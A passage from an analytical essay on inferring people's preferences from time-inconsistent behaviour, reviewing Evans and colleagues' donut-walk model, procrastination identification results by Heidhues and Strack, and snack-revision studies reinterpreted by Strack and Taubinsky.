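Evans and colleagues say that the three highest-scoring explanations were the same for people and the model. With four categories, this only means that "other" came last for both. Temptation also scored below false belief and preference for both, which is more informative, but the samples are small. If 30% of 31 people give an explanation, the standard error of that share is about 8 percentage points, so categories with similar shares could easily switch order if the experiment were repeated.

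The two sets of scores also measure different things. People's scores are how often they gave each explanation, while the model's are how probable the walk would be if each explanation were true, rescaled so that the four scores sum to 1. The model's scores therefore leave out how common each explanation was to begin with, which people presumably consider.

That omission could affect the order. If walkers' estimates of the probability that D1 is open are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 15% of walkers put it below 0.15. If the model's three types (no discounting, naive and sophisticated) are equally common, a third of walkers are naive. For Alice's walk, including these starting probabilities would cut the odds of false belief against temptation by more than half.

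In the first experiment, where people knew more about Beth, they rated avoiding temptation higher as an explanation than wanting variety, liking the walk or wanting to try the noodle shop. So people sometimes explain a detour by temptation, but they more often think of other explanations when they know less about the walker.

### Donuts twice and the cafe once

The third experiment uses three lunches eaten by the same person. In episodes 1 and 3 they eat at a donut shop, and in episode 2 they take Beth's longer route to the cafe. The question is whether they prefer the cafe or donuts.

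An observer could ignore the maps and only count meals, starting from the assumption that every possible chance of choosing donuts is equally likely. After two donut lunches and one at the cafe, this observer would give a probability of 0.69 that the person prefers donuts. The model of Evans and colleagues, which uses the maps, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe.

The difference comes from Episode 2. A person who prefers donuts has little reason to go to the cafe, and even less to take the long way there. To explain the episode by noise, the observer must suppose that the person chose the wrong restaurant and then an inefficient route to it. A sophisticated person who prefers the cafe would choose both the cafe and the long route on purpose. The same person might also eat donuts on other days, when they can't avoid the shop. One of the three maps has a closed road,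 and Evans and colleagues say that if Beth couldn't take the longer route, she would go straight to D1 unless she valued the cafe enough to be sure of passing D2.

A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and treats episode 2 as noise. It can't predict the next lunch with much confidence, because it now treats the person's choices as unreliable. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) describes a related problem with treating mistakes as noise. A student loses sleep to meet a deadline and misses it anyway. People who know that students tend to underestimate how long work takes can infer that the student wanted to finish earlier. A model with only random noise can't determine whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later, because the noise isn't biased toward either.

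The figure of 0.59 also depends on the prior probability of high noise. Evans and colleagues report that the figure rises when they lower that probability, because noise is the main explanation for someone who prefers donuts making that trip to the cafe.

### Twenty-seven people out of fifty

Of the 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54% said the person prefers the cafe. Evans and colleagues report a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 points and compare the 54% with the model's 59%.

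The interval of plus or minus 7 points looks too narrow, most likely because the 7 points are one standard error. The standard error of a share s among n independent yes-or-no answers is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, which here is the square root of 0.54 × 0.46/50, or 7 points. A 95% interval is about twice as wide on each side, so it runs from 40% to 68%. Narrowing it to plus or minus 7 points would have required about 195 independent answers. Ratings on a sliding scale could also have given a narrower interval, but the paper reports the share of people who chose the cafe and gives no method for the interval.

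With the wider interval, the result is compatible with an even split. If fifty people answered by tossing a coin, 27 or more would answer in favour of the cafe about a third of the time. So the experiment can't show that most people would infer a preference for the cafe, or distinguish people who saw the temptation from people who found the maps confusing and guessed.

The 54% and 59% should be close only if people give each answer with the probability they assign to it. If everyone instead thought the cafe was preferred with probability 0.59 and gave the more likely answer, all 50 would have chosen the cafe.

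The result does count against the idea that everyone simply picks whatever the person ate most often. If they did, nearly all 50 should have answered donuts, but only 23 did.

The link to temptation is weaker. Evans and colleagues write that people in their first two experiments explained episode 2 as sophisticated planning, but in the second experiment that explanation scored below false belief and preference. In their defence, the noodle shop isn't closed on the third experiment's map, which makes the main false-belief explanation less plausible. Still, the researchers could have asked the 50 people why they chose their answer. Some may have thought that anyone who walks that far for lunch must like it, without considering temptation.

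It is also not certain what people meant by "prefers". Someone could accept that Beth was avoiding temptation and still say she prefers donuts but makes herself go to the cafe. Sela, Berger and Kim (2017), in *How Self-Control Shapes the Meaning of Choice*, found something similar when people judged their own choices. In a pilot study, 104 people recalled a choice and rated from 1 to 7 how well it reflected their preferences. Choices made with high self-control averaged 4.39, while those made with low self-control and those unrelated to self-control both averaged about 5.3.

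In a further experiment, 150 people chose a car and then unscrambled sentences, which contained words such as "willpower" for some people and "indulge" for others. Those who had read words about high self-control rated the car as reflecting their preferences about half a point less. Sela and colleagues didn't test judgements about other people. But if the effect extends to those judgements, recognising Beth's self-control could make people less willing to say that she prefers the cafe, whereas in the model it makes that conclusion more likely.

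According to Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019), established theories of self-control count indulgence as a failure only if the person sees it as violating their own more important long-term goals. Two donuts don't show whether the walker has such a goal. Of the three lunches, only the one with the detour suggests one.

### Human judges as a standard

Even with a larger sample, agreement with people would support the model only if people are good at this kind of inference. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites research showing that children recognise by about 18 months that other people can like different things. In *People learn other people’s preferences through inverse decision-making*, adults ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. The researchers' model predicted the rankings closely, with average correlations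 of 0.98 for pleasant items such as candy and 0.90 for unpleasant ones such as electric shocks.

Individuals differed from the average, though. When the items were unpleasant, a rule using a single feature of the choice, such as the number of options turned down, predicted the rankings of 21 of 39 people better than the full model. Different people also seemed to use different features.

A reasonable shortcut can still give the wrong answer. Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg, in *Action understanding with presentational goals*, showed 100 people stories in which a character called Red takes a piece of fruit, first unobserved and then while a character called Purple watches. People judged how much Red cares what Purple thinks. The marginals of the joint posterior from the researchers' model matched these judgements poorly, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation rose to 0.97 after the researchers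 made two changes. They had the model assume that Red wanted to seem kind to a third character, and they assumed that some people use a simple rule by which Red cares if Red's choice changes when Purple is watching, and otherwise doesn't care at all.

The second half of that rule is a mistake, because someone who is generous both in private and in public may still care a great deal about their reputation. Adding the rule makes the model match people's judgments of Red more closely, but it also makes the model's inferences about what Red wants less accurate.

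People's own tastes can also affect their judgements. In simulations for *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, learners who partly relied on their own preferences predicted other people's slightly better on average, because most people share the majority's tastes. But one form of this influence continued after substantial evidence that the other person was different. Swapping the cafe and the donut shop on the maps would be a simple check on the 54%. If people's answers still favoured the cafe after they saw someone eat there twice and take a long detour to a donut shop, those answers would depend more on their views about food than on the route.

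An even better test would have observers judge real people whose preferences the researchers know. In *It's not all about choices*, 46 observers watched other people decide how to divide money. The observers learned the deciders' preferences from their choices, and also from decision times alone. PsyPost's *Decision speed a new window into hidden social preferences* reports that observers did slightly better than chance even when they saw neither choices nor decision times, which suggests that some of their accuracy came from general assumptions about people.

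That kind of test is harder to run for temptation. When people divide money, researchers can reasonably treat a long series of choices as evidence of what they prefer. But the question about Beth is whether her choices show what she prefers, so observing more of her lunches can't answer it. The researchers would need other evidence, such as what she chooses for next week or whether she would pay to have D2 closed.

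## Work left until the deadline

A student who hands in an essay an hour before the deadline may not care much about it. Alternatively, they may have kept meaning to start but put it off every day, or they may have spent the week waiting for a free afternoon. As with Alice's donut, what the behaviour shows about the student's values depends on which explanation is true.

### Ten days to do one task

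*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, the online textbook by Evans and co-authors, includes a small model of this problem. A person has ten days to do a task. Working immediately reduces the person's utility by 1 and brings a reward the next day. Each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1. The person waits for eight days and works on the ninth, the last day that leaves time to collect the reward.

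Someone who doesn't discount and thinks the reward is worth the work should start on day one, because waiting only makes the reward smaller. A naive discounter may wait. Suppose the reward is 4 and k = 2. On day one, working immediately is worth −1 + 4/3, or 0.33, while working tomorrow seems to be worth −1/3 + 3.9/5, or 0.45. The person therefore plans to work tomorrow, but the next day they prefer to wait another day for the same reason. On the ninth day they can't put it off again. The reward is down to 3.2, so working is worth −1 + 3.2/3, or 0.07, and they work because this is slightly better than nothing.

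The textbook compares two models an observer might use. The always-optimal model assumes the person doesn't discount, and attributes any failure to take the best option to softmax noise. The other model also allows naive discounting, with k equal to 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. Both models treat the costs as known. The reward can be 0.5 or any whole number from 2 to 8, all equally likely at first, and alpha ranges from 0.1, which is very noisy, to 1,000.

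The next table gives approximate values, recalculated from the textbook's settings.

| | Before day one | After eight days of waiting | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, always-optimal model | 4.4 | 0.5 | about 5 |
| Expected reward, discounting allowed | 4.4 | about 3 | about 6 |
| Probability that alpha is 1 or less, always-optimal model | 0.30 | 0.01 | over 0.99 |
| Probability that alpha is 1 or less, discounting allowed | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
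| Expected k, discounting allowed | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Under the always-optimal model, a few days of waiting are strong evidence that the person doesn't care about the task. The probability that the reward is only 0.5, too little to justify the work, rises from 0.13 to 0.39 after one day of waiting, 0.87 after four and 0.99 after eight. When the person then does the work, it looks as if they passed up a good option eight times, which the model can fit only if their choices are close to random.

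The model with discounting can keep the same noise estimate. It raises its estimate of how much the person values the reward and infers that the person discounts steeply.

The two models also differ in what they predict before the last chance to work. The textbook reports that the always-optimal model gives a probability of 0.005 that the person will do the work, and the other model gives about 0.2. Most people who have had a deadline would find 0.005 too low. To see why the second figure isn't higher, ignore noise and list the rewards that fit each value of k:

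| k | Rewards for which the person waits eight days | Of these, rewards for which they then work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 1 | 0.5, 2 | None |
| 2 | 0.5, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | All eight | 6, 7, 8 |

Sixteen combinations are consistent with the person's waiting, and the person works on the ninth day in only four of them. The probability of work that day is therefore 0.25, or about 0.2 with noise. In the other twelve, the reward is too small or the discounting too steep for the work to seem worthwhile even at the last moment.

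The prediction therefore depends on the values of k that the observer allows. If the largest value allowed had been 1, the model with discounting would have given almost as high a probability as the other model to the work never getting done. A k of 2 is very steep, since it makes a reward worth only a third as much if it comes a day later. The example needs such steep discounting because each day of waiting carries a penalty of 0.1. Without that penalty, a naive person with any k above zero would leave the work until the last moment for rewards between 1 + k and 1 + 2k.

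Both models also assume that the work is equally burdensome every day. A person who thinks the task is worth doing then has no good reason to wait, so the observer has to attribute any delay to either noise or discounting.

### Waiting for an easier day

Now suppose the cost varies. A person must do a task within three days, and each morning they learn what it would cost to do it that day. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The person has no present bias and doesn't discount.

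If they wait until day three, they have to do the task, at an average cost of 50. So on day two they should do it only if it costs less than 50. On day one, they have a 50% chance of doing it on day two, at an average cost of 25, and a 50% chance of doing it on day three, at an average cost of 50. Waiting therefore costs 37.5 on average, so they should do the task on day one only if it costs less than that.

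An observer of many such people sees 37.5% of them do the task on day one, 50% of the rest do it on day two, and everyone left do it on day three. These completion rates, each the share of people with the task still to do who do it that day, rise towards the deadline, although nobody here is procrastinating. Nearly a third of these people finish on the last day because neither of the first two days was convenient enough.

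This provides an alternative explanation to present bias that the ten-day model left out. With only two days, a person with present bias beta decides whether to work on day one by comparing that day's cost with beta times the average cost on day two. This assumes delta is 1, which is reasonable over a few days. If half the people work on day one, the median cost must equal beta times the mean.

If beta is 1, the median effort the task takes equals the mean, as in any symmetric distribution. If beta is 0.7, the median is 0.7 of the mean, so the distribution has to be lopsided, with many days when the task takes little effort and a few when it takes a great deal. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the effort follows a bell curve, has this shape. Its median divided by its mean is e^(−sigma²/2), where sigma is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and this ratio is 0.7 when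 sigma is about 0.84. If the task takes an hour on average, it takes less than 42 minutes on half of all days.

Both explanations are plausible for something like a tax form, and both predict that exactly half the people will work on day one. Whether an observer infers present bias therefore depends on the cost distribution they assume. An observer who assumes symmetric costs will conclude that these people have no present bias, while one who assumes log-normal costs will conclude that they do, because the median of any log-normal distribution is below its mean.

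### Why any rising pattern fits any present bias

More days might seem to help, because the observer would then have a whole series of completion rates to explain. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that they don't. Their theorems rest on these assumptions:

- The payoff from doing the task comes from the same distribution every day, independently of other days, and the person knows the distribution.
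- The person discounts with some beta and delta, and never forgets the task.
- The observer knows the exact completion rate for each day, as if from unlimited data.

Most of these assumptions make the observer's job easier, which strengthens a negative result. If the distribution could change from day to day, for instance, the observer could explain any data by supposing that the task's disutility is either 0 or 1, and that the probability of it being 0 on a given day equals that day's completion rate.

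The first theorem is that completion rates never fall as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's beta and delta and however naive they are. For an unpleasant task, the reason is the same as in the three-day example. As the days run out, people have fewer chances of an easier day, so they become willing to do the task on harder ones.

The next two theorems prove the converse. If a series of completion rates never falls and stays strictly between 0% and 100%, then for any beta and delta, some distribution of payoffs makes a sophisticated person produce exactly that series. The same holds for a fully naive person if delta is below 1 and there is a penalty for not doing the task. Heidhues and Strack don't prove it for partially naive people. For sophisticated people, they extend the result to compulsory tasks, where the last completion rate is 100%.

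The three-day example shows how this can happen. The people in it had a beta of 1 and costs spread evenly from 0 to 100. Now consider someone with a beta of 0.7 and only three possible costs:

| Cost | Share of days |
|---|---|
| 10 | 37.5% |
| 30 | 12.5% |
| 85 | 50% |

The average cost is 50. On day two, putting the task off feels like it costs 0.7 × 50, or 35. This person therefore works if the cost is 10 or 30, which happens half the time. On day one, they expect waiting to cost 32.5 on average, which feels like 22.75, so they work only if the cost is 10. Their completion rates on days one, two and three are 37.5%, 50% and 100%, the same as before. A naive and a sophisticated person would behave identically, because both expect to work on day two if the cost is 10 or 30.

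As with donuts chosen at a counter, an observer can't decide between these two explanations by watching more people. The present bias in this example also does little harm. The person makes a mistake only when the task costs 30 on day one, and in that case waiting costs them an extra 2.5 on average.

Heidhues and Strack give a more realistic example, in which someone has thirty days to pay a parking fine. They compare a person who has no present bias with a sophisticated person whose beta is 0.8, and give each a different log-normal distribution of costs. The two completion rates differ by less than half a percentage point on every day, and both are just over 73% on the last day. Late completion therefore need not be a sign of procrastination, though other researchers had taken it as one, for example when people chose a health plan close to the deadline.

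The same problem arises when effort costs change randomly and continuously over time instead of starting afresh every day. *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2020) finds that, with such costs, a sophisticated discounter behaves like a time-consistent person with a smaller reward for doing the task. An observer who assumes time consistency would therefore underestimate how much this person wants the task done.

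Falling completion rates would contradict the first theorem if they came from one person, but real data usually mix different kinds of people. A group's rates can fall even when each person in it fits the theorem. If half of a group does the task at once and the other half always waits for the last of three days, the group's completion rates are 50%, 0% and 100%.

### How assumed costs change the estimate

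Researchers usually estimate beta by assuming a family of distributions and finding the beta that fits best. Heidhues and Strack test this method on made-up data for which they know the true beta. The person in the data has five days to do a task, a beta of 1 and payoffs drawn from a uniform distribution centred on zero, so the task is pleasant on some days and unpleasant on others. An earlier version of the paper, *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019), gives the example of a self-employed parent who has promised to take a child to a play before its run ends. The parent enjoys the outing unless work is busy. In the made-up data, the completion rates for days one to five are 26%, 30%, 37.5%, 50% and 100%.

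They then suppose that a researcher knows these rates exactly, along with delta and the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs. The researcher is wrong only about the shape of the distribution. These are the best-fitting estimates of beta:

| Assumed distribution | Estimate if naive | Estimate if sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 |
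| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.57 |

All four wrong distributions are standard choices, and each makes a time-consistent person look present-biased. The normal distribution reproduces the completion rates almost perfectly despite being wrong, so a good fit does not rule out this error. A researcher who tried all four and kept the best-fitting one would report a naive person with a beta of about 0.82.

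If payoffs vary from day to day with a logistic distribution, as in the logistic row, the chance of working today follows the same formula as the softmax noise in the earlier sections' models. Evans and colleagues use that formula to describe mistakes, but here it describes sensible responses to changing costs. An observer who uses it to explain when people do a task has therefore already made an assumption about costs, and here that assumption would lower beta from 1 to 0.76.

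Longer deadlines don't solve the problem either. Heidhues and Strack find that the estimates of beta stay well below 1 with 30 or 60 days of data. In a variant with a naive person whose true beta is 0.9, the estimates eventually move further from 0.9 as the number of days grows. When the true distribution is logistic, some wrong assumptions instead make the estimates too high.

If the task is compulsory, or the researcher doesn't know the penalty for missing the deadline, a person with beta and delta both equal to 1 can produce any rising series of completion rates, whatever the mean and variance of the task's burden, as long as the variance is above zero. Knowing roughly how burdensome the task is and how much that varies therefore doesn't rule out time consistency. The researcher would also need to know something about the finer shape of the distribution, such as whether it is symmetric,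 and it is hard to see how anyone would know that for a task like paying a parking fine.

### What people would pay to be rid of the task

Heidhues and Strack show that a different kind of data can help. At the end of each day, the observer could ask people who haven't done the task what they would pay to be rid of it immediately. For a tax return, this is what they would pay to have someone else file it without any effort from them.

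The answers show how much people mind waiting, and how quickly that changes as the deadline approaches. If people are waiting for an easier day, each lost day matters, so they should become willing to pay much more as the days run out. If they are waiting because they dislike doing unpleasant things now, the amount they are willing to pay should change more slowly.

In the three-day example, the person without present bias would pay 37.5 at the end of day one and 50 at the end of day two, while the person with a beta of 0.7 would pay 22.75 and 35. These answers separate the two people, but they don't rule out a beta of 0.7 with different costs. Someone with that beta and costs of about 33, 44 and 107, in the same proportions as before, has the same completion rates and would also pay about 37.5 and 50. Three days of these answers rule out a beta below about 0.62, but they don't rule out any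 value between 0.62 and 1.

Heidhues and Strack find much the same in their five-day example. Even if the researcher correctly takes delta to be 1, any beta between 0.82 and 1.28 fits the completion rates and the payments together. With 20 days, the range becomes very narrow if the researcher already knows delta. If not, a beta of 0.84 still fits a person whose true beta is 1.

This calculation assumes that the person is sophisticated and that each extra dollar matters equally to them, which is reasonable for small sums. The observer also needs exact completion rates and payments for all 20 days, which few real datasets come close to providing.

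In the Heidhues and Strack model, nobody wants to set themselves an earlier deadline, however present-biased or sophisticated they are, because each extra day gives them another chance of a low cost. Not wanting an earlier deadline is therefore no evidence against present bias in this model.

This changes if people expect the task to get harder. Suppose a compulsory task takes 0.9 units of effort today, 1 tomorrow and 1.5 the day after, and a sophisticated person has a beta of 0.5. With two days to do it, they leave it until tomorrow, because tomorrow's effort feels like 0.5 today. With three days, they know they will put it off again tomorrow, because 1.5 will then feel like 0.75. The third day's effort also feels like 0.75 today, so they would rather have the two-day deadline.

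### Tax returns, parking tickets and coursework

Several researchers have tried to estimate present bias from when people do real tasks. In *Procrastination in the Field*, Martinez, Meier and Sprenger (2017) studied about 22,000 low-income tax filers. They estimated when exponential discounters would file and found that actual filing differed substantially, especially near the deadline. Assuming the wrong cost distribution could also produce such a gap, as in the table of estimates above. Heidhues and Strack report that the main analysis assumes logistic variation in costs, and that Martinez and colleagues later added checks with other distributions.

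The later version of the study, *Procrastination in the Field* (2023), has stronger evidence because it tests predictions on data that the researchers didn't use to fit the models. A cost distribution that makes a time-consistent model fit one year's filing dates may not predict what happens when the reward for filing changes. The 2008 Stimulus Act changed that reward, and the model with present bias predicted people's response better than the time-consistent model, which used exponential discounting. Experimental data also linked present bias to filing times. Still, a time-consistent model with a different cost distribution might have done better than the one the researchers tested.

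Parking tickets in New York City have several deadlines, with a further penalty for missing each one. Completion rates should rise before each deadline and drop just after it, so the proof by Heidhues and Strack doesn't directly apply. *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting* (Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider, 2023) uses numerical examples to test whether the extra deadlines help. In one example, a person without present bias faces deadlines on days 20, 40 and 60, with a penalty of 20 for missing each. Paying the ticket takes no effort on 1% of days, and on the rest the effort is equally likely to be any amount up to about 1,500.

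A person with a beta of 0.8 and the same costs pays later. But if their highest possible cost falls to about 1,100, their daily completion rates become almost the same as the first person's. Unlimited data could still separate the two, but Heffetz and colleagues judge the differences too small to use in practice, even though they assumed a simple form for the costs, which made it easier to tell the two people apart.

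They also consider forgetting, which Heidhues and Strack leave out. If people forget quickly, completion rates can fall during the weeks far from any deadline. Neither present bias nor waiting for an easier day would cause such a fall in this model. But a mixture of prompt and slow payers can also cause it.

Heffetz and colleagues recommend looking for changes that affect only one of the explanations. A reminder letter, for example, should matter only to people who have forgotten. In their earlier work on parking tickets, the timing of these letters varied for reasons unrelated to the recipients. To test for present bias, they suggest comparing how people respond to changes in effort and to changes in the fine. Effort is immediate and a fine comes later, so a present-biased person should react more strongly to a change in effort than to an equal change in the fine. However, it is hard to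 find a case where effort changes by an amount researchers can measure.

Researchers can also set the tasks themselves. In *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, students had to complete tasks by a fixed date, and many wanted to set themselves deadlines. The researchers fitted a model of when students stop waiting and found that present bias was fairly widespread, although students seemed to control it when they had several similar tasks. In Heidhues and Strack's model, students want earlier deadlines only if they expect costs to change over time, so a model for these students should allow for that.

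*Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with real work, designed to estimate both how present-biased people are and how well they foresee their bias. Besides recording the day someone finishes, researchers running this kind of experiment can ask people to choose how much work to do later, and then ask again when the time comes.

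## A healthy snack planned, an unhealthy one eaten

In what economists call a revision design, researchers ask people to choose in advance and again on the day. Many researchers who saw people revise their plans mostly in one direction concluded that temptation was the cause.

### Snacks chosen a week ahead

The best-known revision study took place in workplaces in Amsterdam. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees a free snack to be delivered a week later. They could choose fruit (an apple or a banana) or something less healthy, such as a Mars bar or crisps. A week later, the researchers returned with plenty of every snack and asked each person what they wanted right away. The researchers didn't mention the first choice, and if anyone asked about it, they showed a list with only names on it. As far as the employees knew when they first chose, their choice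 was final, so they had reason to take it seriously.

Read and van Leeuwen also varied hunger. They visited either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and told people what time of day they would return. This gave four groups of 50.

| When planning | On the day | Planned fruit | Switched from fruit | Switched to fruit | Took fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% | 5% | about 8% |
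| Not hungry | Hungry | 44% | 82% | 7% | about 12% |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 56% | 69% | 0% | about 18% |
| Not hungry | Not hungry | 74% | 62% | 8% | about 30% |

The two columns on switching show the percentage who switched among people who had planned on fruit and among those who had not. Across all four groups, 49% planned on fruit and 17% took it. About 70% of those who had planned on fruit switched, compared with about 5% of the others.

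The switch is easy to read as temptation. Both choices were between the same snacks, to be eaten at the same time on the same day, so an exponential discounter who preferred the fruit a week ahead would still prefer it on the day. Growing hunger can't fully explain the switch, because two of the groups were about as hungry when they planned as when they ate. Read and van Leeuwen compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. They knew how much they wanted the chocolate, but they expected to have more self-control next week than they had now.

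Read and van Leeuwen also expected women to give in more often than men, because an earlier survey had found that more women than men saw sweet foods as pleasant but unhealthy. On the day, women did take significantly more unhealthy snacks than men, although they had planned on slightly fewer.

Ericson and Laibson later called the study "a canonical example of a preference reversal".

### A consistent planner who revises four times in five

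Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, argue that people with no present bias could have made the same choices. In their example, a person prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility on 80% of days. On the other 20% they feel gorged and prefer the healthy snack by 5 units. A week ahead, they don't know which kind of day it will be. The healthy snack is then better on average by

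0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2.

So they plan on the healthy snack, and four times in five they switch to the unhealthy one. They would make the same plan again, because it protects them from getting a chocolate bar on a day when chocolate would disgust them. Both the plan and the switch are right given what they know at the time.

Strack and Taubinsky then fit the example to the Amsterdam figures. Suppose everyone has these tastes, but 62% of people know a week ahead how they will feel. A fifth of this group plans on the healthy snack and keeps to it. The other 38% don't know, so they all plan on the healthy snack. In total, 50% plan on it and 20% eat it. About 30% switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way.

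In this example, the person's tastes change at random, as Dean says they should, yet most revisions are towards the same snack. This can happen because the plan depends on both how often and how strongly the person will prefer each snack, while a count of revisions reflects only how often. A rare but strong preference can therefore decide the plan but rarely affect the choice on the day.

Strack and Taubinsky show that the example also works with symmetric shocks. Suppose the healthy snack is equally likely to be better by 3 or worse by 1. It is better by 1 on average, so the person always plans to eat it, but half the time they switch to the unhealthy one. If half the population is like this and the other half always prefers the unhealthy snack, healthy choices fall from 50% when planning to 25% when eating.

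If the people in Amsterdam were consistent, though, their shocks must have been lopsided. For a consistent person who plans on fruit, fruit's average advantage must be positive. With symmetric shocks, the advantage is at or above that average at least half the time, so the person should switch no more than half the time. In Amsterdam, about 70% of roughly 100 people switched, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

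The more people switch, the more lopsided their preferences must be. If everyone who planned on fruit had the same tastes and 70% switched, then on the days they still wanted fruit, they must have wanted it at least 2.3 times as strongly as they wanted the unhealthy snack on the other days. For the group that was hungry both times, where 82% switched, the figure is about 4.6. Strack and Taubinsky don't find such cravings for healthy food far-fetched. The cravings seem plausible after a heavy lunch, but less so at half past four among hungry people, although only 11 people in that group planned on fruit.

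Another result in the study is harder to reconcile with consistent planning. Among people choosing a snack for late afternoon a week later, 44% planned on fruit if they had just eaten lunch, but only 22% did if they were hungry. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the hour at which the researchers asked was unrelated to how hungry people would be in a week, so a planner with correct expectations would have ignored it. Read and van Leeuwen call this an empathy gap, meaning that people find it hard to imagine wanting something other than what they want now. This suggests that many of these plans were not the careful averages in Strack and Taubinsky's example, although an empathy gap is not the same as temptation.

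### Only a certain reversal rules out consistency

The snack example is a special case of a theorem. Strack and Taubinsky assume that the observer knows exactly how often a person holds each ranking of the options on the day, which no real study could find out. They first consider options that lie along a line, such as the share of a job to do today. Preferences are single-peaked if the person has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. With only two snacks, any strict preference is single-peaked.

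If the observer also knows the person's full advance ranking, the theorem is that the observer can rule out a consistent planner exactly when the person ranks some pair of options one way in advance and always the other way on the day. If the observer knows only part of the advance ranking, a chain of conflicting rankings can also rule one out.

Suppose someone choosing between two snacks plans on fruit but switches to chocolate 99% of the time. An observer can still describe them as consistent by assuming that, on the remaining 1% of days, they want the fruit more than 99 times as strongly as they want the chocolate on the other days. This is implausible, but the choices don't contradict it, because they show which snack the person preferred but not by how much. If the person switches every time, the explanation fails because there are no days on which they could prefer the fruit.

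For three or more foods with no natural order, other patterns can also rule out consistency, but they are uncommon. They can't occur if each food is sometimes the person's favourite, as is always true under softmax noise. An observer who treats that noise as changing taste could fit a consistent planner to any such set of plans and revisions.

Strack and Taubinsky know of no revision study in which people reversed a ranking with certainty. They also show that ruling out inconsistency is at least as hard as ruling out consistency. If a person's ranking on the day sometimes differs from their plan, an account in which their preferences changed for no good reason also fits the behaviour.

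Both explanations can fit the behaviour, but they need not be equally likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that present bias would lead most people to abandon a healthy plan in half of all studies, and that taste shocks would do so in a tenth. Observing this result in one study then multiplies the odds of present bias against taste shocks by five. Strack and Taubinsky write that revisions in most studies go towards whatever is more immediately gratifying, and that this is unlikely to be a coincidence. Similar studies cover video rentals, debt repayment and work as well as food. Present bias explains all of them with one assumption, whereas explaining them with consistent planning requires suitable taste shocks in each.

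### Dividing work between two dates

A choice between two snacks shows little about how strongly a person prefers one, so economists have run experiments in which people choose an amount. In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had people divide a fixed set of tedious tasks between two dates. People did this in advance and again when the first date arrived, and either decision could be the one that counted. The researchers also ran a matching study with money. They found very little inconsistency in the choices about money and considerably more present bias in the choices about work.

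Strack and Taubinsky use figures roughly like those from the work experiment to show how much an estimate of beta depends on assumptions about shocks. In advance, people allocate 50% of the work to the first date. When that date arrives, they choose 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With these figures, about a third of revisions would be towards more work on the first date, so the reversals are far from certain.

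A smaller example of theirs, recast here in dollars, can be solved by hand. A person has $42 to spend over two weekends and plans to spend $21 on each. When the first weekend comes, they spend $30 half the time and $14 the other half, which averages $22, or $1 more than planned. If their utility from spending is logarithmic, they divide the money in proportion to each weekend's weight, meaning how much it matters to them, after multiplying next weekend's weight by beta. In advance, each weekend has an average weight of 1.

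| What they learn when the first weekend comes | Weights (this, next) if they spend $30 | Weights (this, next) if they spend $14 | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much this weekend matters | 1.67 and 1 | 0.33 and 1 | 0.67 |
| How much next weekend matters | 1 and 0.33 | 1 and 1.67 | 1.2 |
| Something about both | 1.25 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 1.5 | 1 |

In the first row, for example, next weekend's weight stays at 1. Spending $30 and leaving $12 is a ratio of 2.5, so this weekend's weight must be 2.5 × beta. Spending $14 and leaving $28 makes it 0.5 × beta. The average of the two is 1.5 × beta, which must equal 1, so beta is 0.67.

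All three rows fit the same spending exactly, but the person is present-biased in the first, favours the future in the second and is consistent in the third. The third row could describe someone waiting to hear which of the two weekends a friend will visit. The shocks are symmetric in every row, so the problem doesn't depend on unusual cravings.

Estimates of beta from choices about work also depend on the assumptions. Suppose the burden of doing a share of the work on a given date rises with the square of that share. If the two dates are equally unpredictable and people learn about both when the first arrives, beta is 0.82. If they learn only about the first, it is 0.72, and if they learn only about the second, it is 0.93. If the burden rises with the cube of the share, these three estimates become 0.67, 0.41 and 1.11. When shocks to the two dates are related, Strack and Taubinsky get values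 as low as 0.15 and as high as 8.17. The most extreme values are implausible, but even modest changes in the assumptions can turn an estimate of strong present bias into an estimate of none.

### Putting a price on each snack

All these examples lack information about how strongly people feel on different days. Observers can measure this if people can trade the snack or the work against something whose value to them doesn't change between the day they plan and the day they act.

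Strack and Taubinsky illustrate this by adding money to the snack experiment. Suppose that a week ahead, a person would give up $1 of a later payment to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, they would give up $1 for the unhealthy snack 80% of the time and $5 for the healthy snack 20% of the time. On average, the healthy snack is then worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1, or $0.20, more than the unhealthy one. A consistent planner would have offered $0.20 in advance, not $1. The observer can therefore tell that this person is inconsistent without assuming anything about how lopsided the shocks are.

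The method depends on three conditions:

- The value of the money doesn't depend on which snack the person gets.
- Hunger, or whatever else changes between the plan and the day, doesn't change what the money is worth.
- The observer knows how utility rises with money. For small sums, it is reasonable to assume that each dollar adds the same amount.

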